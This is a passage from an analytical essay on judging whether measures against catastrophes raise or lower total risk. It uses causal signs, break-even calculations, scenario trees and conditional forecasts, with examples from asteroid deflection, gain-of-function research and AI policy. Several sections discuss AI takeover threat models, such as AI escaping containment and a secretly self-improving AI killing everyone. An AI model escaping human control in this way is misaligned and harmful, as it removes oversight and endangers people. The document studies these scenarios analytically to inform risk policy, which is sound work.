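Sometimes a rough ranking of strengths is enough, and experts only have to say which links are strong. Renooij and van der Gaag call a link strong if it changes a probability by at least some cut-off amount, and weak otherwise. In their simplified medical example, antibiotics cure typhoid, which causes diarrhoea, but they also disturb the gut's bacteria, which causes it too. With a cut-off of 0.3, both links in the typhoid path are strong and both links in the bacterial path are weak. The typhoid path therefore lowers the probability of diarrhoea by at least 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the bacterial path raises it by at most 0.09, so on balance antibiotics don't make diarrhoea more likely.

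This works because the two paths are equally long. Two strong links in a row may have a combined effect as low as 0.09, which could be smaller than the effect of a single weak link. A long path can therefore have a weaker effect than a short one, even if each of its links is stronger.

Liu and Wellman's own method brings in numbers gradually. The computer first drops every node that can't affect the answer and tries to find the sign from the remaining signs alone. If it gets a "?", it picks a node close to where the ambiguity arose, removes that node by averaging over its possible values, and works out signs for the arrows that replace it. It repeats this process until it has an answer. In the flu example it would have to remove both flu and pain, so it would save no work. But if that small diagram were part of a larger one, the computer could do the rest with signs.

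They tested the method on random networks of ten nodes, using 10,000 networks in each of four settings. Every arrow had a definite sign, and they kept only networks in which the true overall effect was also definite. In sparse networks, which had about 14 arrows after the first step, the method had to remove 70% to 73% as many nodes as a full calculation would have. In dense networks, with about 26 arrows, it had to remove about 85% as many.

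The method saves only a modest amount of computing, and Renooij and van der Gaag note that it requires a complete numerical model from the start. People who study catastrophes seldom have such a model, but they could still follow the same order of work, putting signs on the whole diagram first and then estimating probabilities only around the places where the signs conflict.

No method is likely to be fast in every case. Liu and Wellman proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problems grow. They take any network that contains a yes-or-no event Y with an unknown probability p, and attach two more events, D and T. With suitable numbers, T has probability 1 − p if D happens and εp if it doesn't, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that they can choose. D then raises the probability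 of T, or leaves it the same, exactly when

1 − p ≥ εp, which means p ≤ 1/(1 + ε).

They could narrow down p, if it is above one half, by changing ε and finding the sign each time, and a similar set-up covers values below one half. A fast method for finding signs would therefore also give a fast way to estimate probabilities in any network, a task other researchers had already shown to be NP-hard.

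Risk analysts' causal diagrams are usually small enough for a computer to solve immediately. The proof is still relevant to them because, in Liu and Wellman's construction, the direction of the effect depends on whether one probability is above or below a threshold. Finding the direction in such a case requires at least a rough estimate of that probability.

### Break-even calculations

Analysts often have an estimate for the helpful path and almost nothing for the harmful one. They can then calculate the break-even value, which is how large the harm would have to be to cancel the benefit, and ask whether the harm is plausibly that large.

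Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe is 10% and that a measure removes a fifth of this risk, leaving 8%. The measure also creates a new and independent way for the same catastrophe to happen, with probability r. The world has to escape both dangers, so

P(C | do(measure)) = 1 − (1 − 0.08)(1 − r) = 0.08 + 0.92r.

This equals the original 10% when r = 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%. If the added risk is higher, the measure does net harm. The break-even value is slightly more than the 2 percentage points that the measure removes, because the new danger makes no difference in the 8% of cases where the catastrophe happens anyway.

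In general, if the original risk is p and the measure removes a fraction f of it, the break-even value is pf / (1 − p(1 − f)):

| Risk without the measure | Break-even if the measure removes a fifth | Break-even if it removes half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.50% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.05% |

The rarer a catastrophe is, the smaller the side effect that can make a measure against it harmful overall. A precaution against a one-in-a-thousand danger, for example, does more harm than good unless its harmful side effects are very small.

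The benefit is usually uncertain as well. If the measure might remove anything from 5% to 40% of a 10% risk, the break-even value lies between about 0.55% and 4.3%. Across this range of estimates, the measure lowers total risk if the added risk is below 0.55% and raises it if the added risk is above 4.3%. Between those values it could do either, and the analyst knows how much more precise the estimates have to become. These break-even values assume that the two dangers are independent. If the same circumstances, such as a careless government, tend to produce both, the new danger will more often strike where the catastrophe would have happened anyway, and the break-even value will be higher.

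### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, has studied a case that involves most of these difficulties. A nuclear explosion near an asteroid could push it off a collision course with Earth. A 2007 NASA study rated such explosions 10 to 100 times more effective than the non-nuclear alternatives. But keeping nuclear devices for this purpose might also change the risk of nuclear war.

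Baum's publications discuss several paths, which can be given signs according to their effect on the probability of a global catastrophe:

| Path from a nuclear deflection programme | Sign |
|---|---|
| It deflects asteroids, so fewer large ones hit Earth | − |
| It slows nuclear disarmament, and the remaining weapons make major wars more severe | + |
| It slows nuclear disarmament, and the remaining weapons deter major wars | − |
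| It weakens the taboo against using nuclear weapons | + |

The sum is "?", and two of the conflicting paths run through the same node, the number of nuclear weapons in the world.

In *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?*, Baum (2015) put impacts large enough to threaten civilisation at about one per 100,000 years. He thought it reasonable to assume a nuclear war every 100 to 1,000 years with current arsenals, and he expected the two disasters to have similar consequences. On these figures, even if nuclear devices removed the whole asteroid risk, raising the risk of nuclear war by between a thousandth and a hundredth of its present level would cancel the benefit.

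The break-even value is probably lower. A book chapter on *planetary defence* gives a frequency of only one impact per 500,000 years for asteroids more than a kilometre across, which would make the break-even value a fifth as large. Astronomers have found 854 asteroids of at least that size and suspect there are dozens more, according to the Arms Control Association's *Planetary Defense*. Baum (2019) argues in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* that if other methods are also in use, nuclear explosives may be needed only for the largest and most imminent collisions. In that case, they would remove only part of the risk.

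Nobody can measure a change of a tenth of a percent in the risk of nuclear war, or even say with confidence whether the risk would rise or fall. Baum regards asteroid impacts as perhaps the best quantified global catastrophic risk, so better astronomy would do little to settle the question. The main doubt, according to GCRI's summary of the 2019 paper, is whether nuclear weapons make violent conflict worse by making major wars more severe or reduce it by preventing them. If deterrence is the stronger effect, a programme that kept more weapons in existence could lower both risks, but if it is the weaker one, even a small delay to disarmament could outweigh the programme's whole benefit against asteroids.

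Baum's view has shifted. In 2015 he thought a stockpile of 10 or 20 devices deserved serious consideration, as long as it did not delay disarmament. He suggested dividing control among the members of the UN Security Council so that no country could use the stockpile alone. In 2019 he judged, though with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would tend to increase risk overall.

According to his later work, GCRI's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, a conflict with disarmament would arise only in future decades, if the world has far fewer nuclear weapons than it has now. The paper also adds a path that earlier debate had mostly missed, in which a military mistakes an asteroid explosion for an attack and retaliates. In 2018 an asteroid released 173 kilotons of energy above the Bering Sea, and the US military assessed it as a possible nuclear event. Asteroid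 detection programmes can reduce this danger by warning governments in advance. This is a side benefit of the kind Rascoff and Revesz had in mind, but it doesn't count in favour of nuclear explosives, because detection programmes would provide it without them.

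## What does splitting the future into scenarios add?

An analyst who adds up causal paths usually assumes that the rest of the world stays the same. But a measure can also change what kind of world it operates in. A government that spends heavily on making its own AI systems safe, for example, might convince a rival that it is preparing to win a race. Scenario decomposition brings such effects into the calculation. The analyst divides the future into scenarios that don't overlap and together cover every possibility, estimates the probability of each scenario and the risk within it, multiplies the two, and adds up the results:

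P(C) = P(S₁) × P(C | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(C | S₂) + …

To find a measure's net effect, the analyst calculates this sum with and without the measure. The measure can change both factors in every term.

### Helping in every scenario and still raising the risk

Suppose that the countries developing AI will either cooperate or race, and that a measure has these effects (the figures are invented):

| | Chance of a race | Risk under cooperation | Risk in a race | Total risk |
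|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the measure | 30% | 4% | 20% | 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 20% = 8.8% |
| With the measure | 45% | 3% | 18% | 0.55 × 3% + 0.45 × 18% = 9.75% |

The measure lowers the risk whether or not there is a race, yet it raises the total risk by 0.95 percentage points because it makes a race more likely. If the chance of a race had stayed at 30%, the total would have fallen by 1.3 points. But the measure raises that chance to 45%, which shifts 15 percentage points of probability from a scenario with a 3% risk to one with an 18% risk and adds 2.25 points to the total. The total risk would stay the same if the measure raised the chance of a race to about 38.7%.

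An expert could therefore be wrong to recommend the measure even after correctly judging that it would help both under cooperation and in a race.

The example resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment does better in every group of patients but worse overall. In the usual medical version, doctors have given the treatment mostly to sicker patients, so the results within each group are the better guide. Here the measure itself makes the race more likely, so the overall result is the right one to use.

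Analysts can avoid the problem by choosing scenarios that the measure can't influence, such as whether some scientific problem has a solution. The scenarios then have the same probabilities in both sums, so a measure that helps in every scenario must help overall. The direction of the overall effect is in doubt only if the measure helps in some scenarios and harms in others. The pivotal variable is the fact that distinguishes the scenarios where it helps from those where it harms.

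Concentrating AI development in a few projects, a policy that Wiblin discussed with Karnofsky, is an example. Suppose it lowers the risk by 2 percentage points if the main danger is AI escaping control, and raises it by 3 points if the main danger is a small group seizing power. The policy then lowers the total risk only if the probability that escape is the main danger is above 60%. Two people who put that probability at 50% and 70% will disagree about the policy even if they agree about its effect in each scenario.

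### Searching for the pivotal variable

An analyst can easily see what matters when there are two scenarios, but not when there are dozens of uncertain quantities. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making for such problems. They simulate a proposed plan on a computer in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and record where it meets its goals and where it fails. An algorithm then looks for the few conditions that best separate the failures from the successes, a step called scenario discovery.

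One common algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly cuts off a thin slice along one variable, each time choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining futures. It might find that a water company's plan fails if demand grows by more than 2% a year and rainfall drops by more than a tenth. The scenarios come out of the analysis, whereas in ordinary scenario planning experts choose them at the start and may choose ones that have little bearing on the decision.

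A study of climate policy done before these algorithms were available used the same approach with simpler statistics. The researchers compared a carbon tax, subsidies for low-emission technology, both together, and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they tested the policies in 1,611 futures. All the futures matched the economic growth and energy use of the previous fifty years, but their emissions by the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two options.

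The researchers then found the five inputs most strongly correlated with emissions. Four concerned obstacles to the spread of new technology, such as buyers' aversion to risk, and the fifth was the damage from climate change. The tax alone was the best policy only where the obstacles or the damage were small. The researchers then drew a chart of the probabilities a person might give to large obstacles and to high damage, and marked which policy did better at each point, so readers who disagreed about those probabilities could find their positions on the chart. A search program looked for counterexamples among the inputs they had not yet examined and found none.

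In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that methods like this can repair communication between experts, officials and the public. There is still little evidence of such benefits. Researchers have tested some of the tools in laboratory and field experiments, but the method's developers say it needs much more evaluation.

People who work on AI policy have hardly tried this method. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong that cites work from 2026, recommends it for AI governance, and its author knew of nobody using it there. The proposal includes several effects whose direction depends on a further fact. For instance, if the United States is comfortably ahead of China in AI, whether a larger lead is good depends on whether the country uses it for safety and coordination or for conquest. If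 the two countries are close, that could lead them to negotiate or to race faster.

The climate researchers could reject any version of their model that did not reproduce fifty years of data, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to test a model against. An algorithm can also identify a pivotal variable only if someone thought to include it as an input. The proposal's author adds that several think tanks using versions of one model would tend to make the same mistakes.

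### Does safety work only postpone failure?

The race example depended on a measure making a dangerous scenario more likely. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that much AI safety work has this effect. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

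Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI can be expected to be when it first fails, the worse the outcome can be expected to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

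It follows that people should not take the safety measures. The reasoning applies only to measures that let the danger grow. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't lead anyone to build more dangerous instruments. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle in which anyone who rejects the conclusion must decide which premise is false. They consider three kinds of reply.

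**Optimism** denies that failure is certain. One reply is that making disasters rarer is not enough, because a longer wait gives AI more time to become powerful. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and three obstacles are said to stand in the way. Every safeguard relies on people and devices that can fail. Each step towards perfect safety is harder than the one before, while causing damage takes no precision. And even if safety and danger are evenly matched on average, danger will exceed safety at some point.

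The strength of this answer depends on the period considered. A system with a constant 1% chance of failing each year is about 99% likely to fail within 500 years. If the annual chance starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the system has less than a 10% chance of ever failing. If the annual chance falls at the same rate but human fallibility keeps it from going below 0.1%, failure becomes more likely than not after a little over 600 years, but its probability in the first 50 years is only about 11%. The first premise is therefore plausible over thousands of years, but much less so over the few decades that most policies are meant to cover.

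The argument doesn't depend on complete certainty, though. Suppose that without safety measures, a failure is certain to come early and has a 5% chance of becoming a catastrophe. With the measures, the failure is either prevented or comes late, and a late failure has a 20% chance of becoming a catastrophe. The measures then lower the total risk only if their chance of preventing failure is above 75%. If a late failure has only an 8% chance of becoming a catastrophe, that threshold falls to 37.5%.

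**Mitigation** is a reason to reject the second premise, since people can limit the damage when AI fails, as a net limits the harm from a fall. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI system might release. But they think mitigation faces the same obstacles as prevention, and that it may affect when failures happen. Even if it leaves the average date unchanged, it could make both very early and very late failures more likely, which is harmful if damage grows steeply with time. If damage equals the square of the number of years before failure, a failure after 5 years does 25 units of damage, while an even chance of failure after 2 or 8 years does 34 on average. They accept that the argument does not apply to some measures. For example, handles fixed to the rock would let the climber go higher, but she could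 also grab them as she fell, which might reduce the harm.

**Holism** is their name for replies based on what happens after the first failure. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but is obviously right because fewer people die in total. They agree, but argue that nobody can be so sure about the later disasters with AI. Destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself. AI safety measures might also attract investment and bring the final disaster forward.

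Holists also reply that people learn from failures, and that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. But a fall puts the climber back on the ground, whereas an AI accident leaves the computers, the models and the knowledge of how to build them in place. Developers can continue from where they were unless they or their governments decide to stop in response to the accident. Withholding safety measures therefore reduces the risk of a later catastrophe only if small accidents lead to restraint, and those accidents are themselves harmful.

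The third premise doesn't hold for every measure either. In *AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that it overlooks pausing or halting AI development, the main proposal of prominent critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. A pause is like persuading the climber to stop where she is. The paper does mention bans on some AI research and limits on hardware as possible consequences of the argument. The argument is a stronger objection to measures that make AI safe enough to sell and extend, and another reader admitted that their own alignment methods were open to it.

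### Trees of catastrophe

Some analysts split the future into a sequence of events instead of a few complete scenarios. Engineers who study nuclear power stations use fault trees, which start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for AI that becomes far more intelligent than people by repeatedly improving itself. In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions:

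- Such an AI is possible.
- Someone builds an AI that can start the process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Its designers fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not arrive at safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on its goals.

Preventing any one of these conditions would be enough. The tree does not include probabilities, because many were too uncertain to estimate without much more research, but it still shows how one change can affect two branches in opposite ways. If someone builds the first self-improving AI early, it may run on slower computers and improve more gradually, which makes it easier to contain. But its designers will have had less time to work out how to make its goals safe. A measure that delays AI would therefore make unsafe goals less likely but a failure of containment more likely.

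Sometimes even the shape of the tree is uncertain. Barrett and Baum labelled some junctions "AND/OR?" because they did not know whether one failed safety measure would make the AI's goals unsafe or several would have to fail. This distinction can matter more than the individual probabilities. If four measures each have an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 0.16%, but the chance that at least one fails is 59%.

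An event tree starts from the present and branches forwards. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses one with four ways for humanity to survive over the next few thousand years. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If they don't, humanity might ban the research. If it doesn't, powerful AI might have goals that lead it to spare people. If it doesn't have such goals, people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The probability of destruction is the product of the four probabilities of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier ways have failed.

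| Chance that each way works, if those before it fail | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist in the top row and the pessimist in the bottom row give estimates of each safeguard's chance of failure that differ by a factor of nine. Over four steps, that difference compounds to a factor of 6,561.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the tree may leave out some ways to survive, so its result is only an upper bound. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted this in principle but doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. They were willing to add a fifth possibility, in which AI systems with safe goals restrain the others.

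Their tree also shows how preventing an accident could backfire. In their "Crucial Scenario", a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. This makes the detection of dangerous systems look successful and removes the best chance of a ban, so nobody stops the development of AI. In 2040, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

Whether a measure raises or lowers the risk depends on the sizes of its two effects. Suppose that preventing accidents raises from 80% to 90% the chance that humanity fails to ban dangerous research. If nothing else changes, the probability of destruction rises by an eighth. To offset this, preventing accidents would also have to cut a later safeguard's chance of failure by a ninth, for example from 45% to 40%.

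*AI Survival Stories* recommends preparing to use any accident that does occur as grounds for restrictions, which it calls accident leveraging. It doesn't conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing one accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban and avoids the harm that the accident would do. It adds that people who favour accident leveraging may have reason to prefer making companies liable for accidents to requiring a licence before release, because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. In their replies to critics, its authors stress that they don't support causing accidents.

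### A forecasting workshop in 2023

Participants in a 2023 workshop tried to estimate how likely an AI accident would be to lead to restrictions. Metaculus, a company that runs a forecasting website, organised the workshop with the Future of Life Institute, which had recently called for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI development. About 20 forecasters and AI specialists met for two days, and on average only five or six people answered each question.

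The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030:

- In "The Pause Perdures", society enforces a limit on AI at about the level of the systems expected to follow GPT-4.
- In "Gatekeeper", an international organisation controls a single superintelligent system and uses it to help prevent rivals.
- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", people hand over more and more decisions to competing companies' AI systems, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply.
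- In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly builds an AI system that improves itself and kills everyone.

These scenarios helped the participants choose questions, but they don't fit the total-probability formula. Two of them include the catastrophe in their description, so it makes little sense to ask how risky those two are. The scenarios also leave out many other possible futures.

The participants gave a 30% chance that the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI by 2025 if there was a "moderate AI catastrophe" before then, and 10% if there wasn't. The definition was broad, covering any AI disaster that led at least one head of state or senior minister from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. The forecast supports the idea that accidents make restrictions more likely, although the participants thought that even after an accident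 there would probably be no limits by 2025.

Metaculus says the participants also expected such limits to increase the number of leading AI developers. They gave a 68% chance of more than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 with limits, and 51% without. Metaculus doesn't label the two figures, but only this order fits the expected increase. The participants reasoned that limits would stop the top companies from pulling ahead by using more computing power. More developers could mean a more intense race, but the group that discussed this thought the benefit of slower progress would probably be larger.

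The formula can show how large the benefit would have to be. Suppose that the risk is 5% with ten or fewer leading developers and 10% with more. The total risk is then 7.55% if the chance of more than ten is 51%, and 8.4% if it is 68%. Limits would therefore have to cut the risk within each scenario by about a tenth to keep the total risk from rising. This calculation assumes that the limits cause the whole difference between the two forecasts. That may be wrong, because circumstances that lead to limits could also lead to more developers.

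The forecasts were rough. The participants' median estimate was that four organisations would be at the frontier when AI first transforms society, with quartiles of two and seven. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a better than even chance of more than ten in 2030, although the two questions were about different moments. Metaculus warned that none of the workshop's forecasts should be treated as fully authoritative.

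### From a thousand years to 33 billion

In the dispute over gain-of-function research, laboratory work that makes pathogens more infectious or more deadly, two groups estimated the same risk from the same data and got answers that differed by a factor of millions. Their estimates multiply the chance of a laboratory accident by the chance that it leads to a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that even a research programme of moderate size would put many lives at risk. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby then used records of laboratory infections to estimate that each laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the upper end, that is an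 average of 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had done such research on H5N1 bird flu, started from the same data but allowed for his laboratory's special precautions. He concluded that an accident would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years.

The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and commissioned an assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports the firm's 2016 estimate of a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in US research would cause a global pandemic.

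| Estimate | Work covered | One accidental pandemic every |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | One laboratory | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| Gryphon Scientific | All such research in the US | 1,000 to 50,000 years |
| Fouchier | Research with his precautions | 33 billion years |

If Fouchier's figure applies to one laboratory, it is 3 million to 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can easily produce a gap this large. Suppose a laboratory adds three safeguards, each of which fails one time in 200. Together they divide the risk by 8 million if they fail independently, but by only 200 if all three fail whenever the laboratory is badly run. Analysts can't tell which assumption is right from infection records at ordinary laboratories.

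A very low estimate is also only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Someone who thought Fouchier was almost certainly right, but gave a 1% chance that the true risk was the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, should expect about one pandemic per million years of one laboratory's work. That is 33,000 times Fouchier's estimate, and nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that he was wrong.

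Later additions introduced more assumptions. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles Gryphon's figure because the firm judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents. It then multiplies by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, which gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) of Gryphon, in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, called for more basic research into laboratory safety, which could replace some of these assumptions with measurements.

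These probabilities leave out pandemics that the research might prevent, so they don't give its net effect, but they imply very different break-even values. On Fouchier's figure, the research lowers the risk of a pandemic if it has almost any benefit. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's, each laboratory would have to prevent at least one pandemic of similar size every 1,000 to 10,000 years. Even that test may be too lenient, because Lipsitch and Galvani argue that such experiments are justified only if safer research could not provide the same benefits. The research would then have to prevent enough pandemics, beyond those that safer research would prevent, to make up for the ones it might cause.

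## What can conditional forecasts say about direction?

Analysts can ask skilled forecasters how likely the catastrophe is if a government adopts the policy and how likely it is if the government doesn't, instead of multiplying assumptions together as both sides did in the gain-of-function dispute. Each answer is a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome given that some other event happens. Subtracting the forecast without the policy from the forecast with it gives a number that looks like the policy's net effect.

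Conditional forecasting is appealing partly because forecasters can allow for every causal path without mapping any of them, including paths that the person asking has never thought of. Researchers can also find out over many questions who forecasts well, because one of the two forecasts can eventually be checked against the outcome whichever choice the government makes. The 2023 workshop's forecasts about computing limits and the number of AI developers were such a pair. But the difference between two conditional forecasts can have the wrong sign as an estimate of the policy's effect, even if both forecasts are perfect.

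### Perfect forecasts, wrong direction

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious warning about some danger, such as a near miss. A warning means that the danger is real, so the risk of catastrophe is higher after one. It also makes governments much more likely to act. The policy they are considering cuts the risk by a quarter in either case (the figures are invented):

| | After a warning | No warning |
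|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 20% | 80% |
| Risk without the policy | 10% | 2% |
| Risk with the policy | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| Chance that governments adopt it | 80% | 10% |

Governments adopt the policy in 24% of possible futures, made up of 16% with a warning and 8% without. Two-thirds of the futures with the policy therefore contain a warning, but only one in 19 of the futures without it does. A forecaster who knows all this should say

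P(C | policy) = 2/3 × 7.5% + 1/3 × 1.5% = 5.5%

P(C | no policy) = 1/19 × 10% + 18/19 × 2% ≈ 2.4%.

The policy appears to more than double the risk. Both forecasts are correct, but they include the news that comes with the policy, because a government that has adopted it has probably had a warning. If someone brought the policy about from outside, warnings would be no more common than before:

P(C | do(policy)) = 0.2 × 7.5% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 2.7%

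P(C | do(no policy)) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

The policy lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage points on net, but comparing the paired forecasts makes it appear to raise the risk by 3.1 points. Even a policy that removed two-thirds of the risk would look slightly harmful here. Statisticians call this confounding, because the warning is a common cause of the policy and the catastrophe.

Confounding can also make a harmful policy look good. Suppose a careful government and a careless one are equally likely to be in power, with risks of 2% and 10% without the policy. The policy raises either risk by a quarter. Careful governments adopt it 80% of the time and careless ones 10%. Forecasters should then give a risk of 3.6% if the policy is adopted and 8.5% if it isn't, even though adopting it raises the average risk from 6% to 7.5%.

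Knowing more brings forecasters closer to the misleading pair of numbers, so better forecasters don't solve the problem. In an example from *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 essay, Americans bet on whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. By assumption, the choice has no effect on the chance of an attack, which is 2/7. But Clinton wins more often in the futures where Kim Jong Un stays in power, and only Kim would attack. Bettors who understand this will put the chance of an attack at 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush does.

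### Changing the question

If forecasters know what the common cause is, they can give separate forecasts for each of its values. In the warning example, they would forecast the risk with and without the policy, both after a warning and after no warning, which makes four forecasts. An analyst then weights these by the overall chance of a warning, using the same chance whether or not governments adopt the policy, and gets 2.7% and 3.6%. The same correction gives 2/7 for both candidates in the election example.

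According to the 2015 essay, this is probably impractical for betting markets, because the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of common causes. Ten yes-or-no causes have 1,024 combinations, and each needs one forecast with the policy and one without it. Experts may also disagree about the common causes, or change their minds while the bets are still open. A reader replied that some causal diagrams allow a much shorter calculation. However, someone still has to draw the diagram, and paired questions were supposed to avoid that work.

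Forecasters also need to avoid conditioning on anything that the policy itself changes. Suppose an analyst made separate forecasts for cooperation and for a race, then weighted them by the same chance of a race with or without the policy. The analyst would wrongly approve the invented measure described earlier, because this method ignores that the measure makes an AI race more likely.

A simpler remedy is to ask for the interventional probability directly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest asking what would happen if a government implemented a policy immediately, with all else held constant. Their example, a steep carbon tax, might work well and still look useless in a paired forecast, because governments would pass it only once Florida was under water. A forecaster who imagines the tax starting today doesn't have to consider what would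 drive politicians to adopt it.

However, "all else constant" should apply only to the state of the world when the policy begins, not to what happens afterwards. A forecaster who also held a rival country's behaviour constant would leave out the rival's reaction, which may be how the policy causes harm.

The larger problem with this wording is that if a government doesn't implement the policy today, nobody can check the forecast of what would happen if it did. Forecasts from the ordinary paired question are easier to score but may get the direction of the policy's effect wrong.

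### Betting on policies

Some people want to use betting markets to answer the paired question. In a conditional market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if some outcome occurs, and the organiser refunds everyone unless the government adopts the policy. A second market offers the same contract but refunds everyone if the government does adopt the policy. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a form of government that would choose policies by comparing the prices in such markets.

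The blogger Dynomight argued in 2025 that this can't work, because the prices show P(C | policy) and decision-makers need P(C | do(policy)). The obvious answer is to let the market make the decision, so that the choice doesn't reflect a warning or hidden motive. The 2015 essay had recommended a binding promise to do this. Dynomight replied with a puzzle about two coins.

Suppose a market lets traders bet on two coins. It will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per bet if that coin lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. A trader is sure that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and the trader thinks there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Other traders may discover which kind of coin B is. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, the market won't flip it, and the trader will get a refund. If it always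 lands heads, the trader will win. So the trader should pay more for coin B than for coin A, even though coin A is the better choice to flip.

Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't fix this, as long as the market refunds bets when the price ends below some cut-off. Suppose two traders agree that the price has an even chance of ending above the cut-off, and that the outcome would then be 60% likely. If the price ends below it, one trader thinks the outcome would be 40% likely and the other thinks 10%, so their overall probabilities are 50% and 35%. They disagree only about cases where both get refunds, so any payout rule gives them the same reason to bet, and their bets can't reveal the difference.

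Hanson accepts that conditional and causal estimates can differ, but he thinks the problem is minor. Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog, describes it under that name. Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* recommends allowing trades by people with inside knowledge of the decision, and announcing its timing just before it is made. Both would help in the warning example, because traders who already know that there has been a warning will compare 7.5% with 10% and get the direction right.

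Other defenders point out that traders can count on a refund only while an option looks likely to lose. Someone whose own bid would push coin B into first place has to consider that the market may flip it. The price of an unlikely option could therefore be badly wrong while the market still picked the best one. Critics answer that the market's choice can itself reveal information. Suppose traders believe that a market approves emergency programmes only when some of them privately expect disaster. A useful programme may then lose because its approval would suggest that disaster is likely.

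Random decisions would break the link between the policy and its causes, but their effect on the forecasts depends on which bets count. Suppose that governments in the warning example decide by coin toss 5% of the time. If all bets stand, the forecasts change only slightly, from 5.5% and 2.4% to 5.2% and 2.5%. If the organiser instead refunds every bet except those on the coin-toss decisions, traders have to forecast 2.7% and 3.6%, which are the causal figures.

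That design has drawbacks. Traders tie up money in bets that will probably not count, although an organiser could let them use the same money in many markets if only one of them will pay out. A company that would profit from a policy can push up the policy's price at little expense, because it rarely has to pay for its bad bets. Somebody also has to act on the coin toss. A city could do this with bus routes, but a government is unlikely to toss a coin over whether to restrict dangerous AI research. In a market on human extinction, nobody could collect winnings if extinction happened.

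Dynomight is right about what the prices mean, and the size of the resulting error depends on how much a decision reveals about the world. A routine decision may reveal little. But governments tend to take drastic measures against catastrophes after something has frightened them, so in these cases the error could easily be larger than the policy's effect.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

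A forecast can also alter the outcome. If an epidemiologist predicts a large outbreak, a government may respond with social distancing and prevent it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a version in which no correct forecast exists. The government acts only if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50%, and acting always prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the true probability zero, and any forecast of 50% or less makes it 100%.

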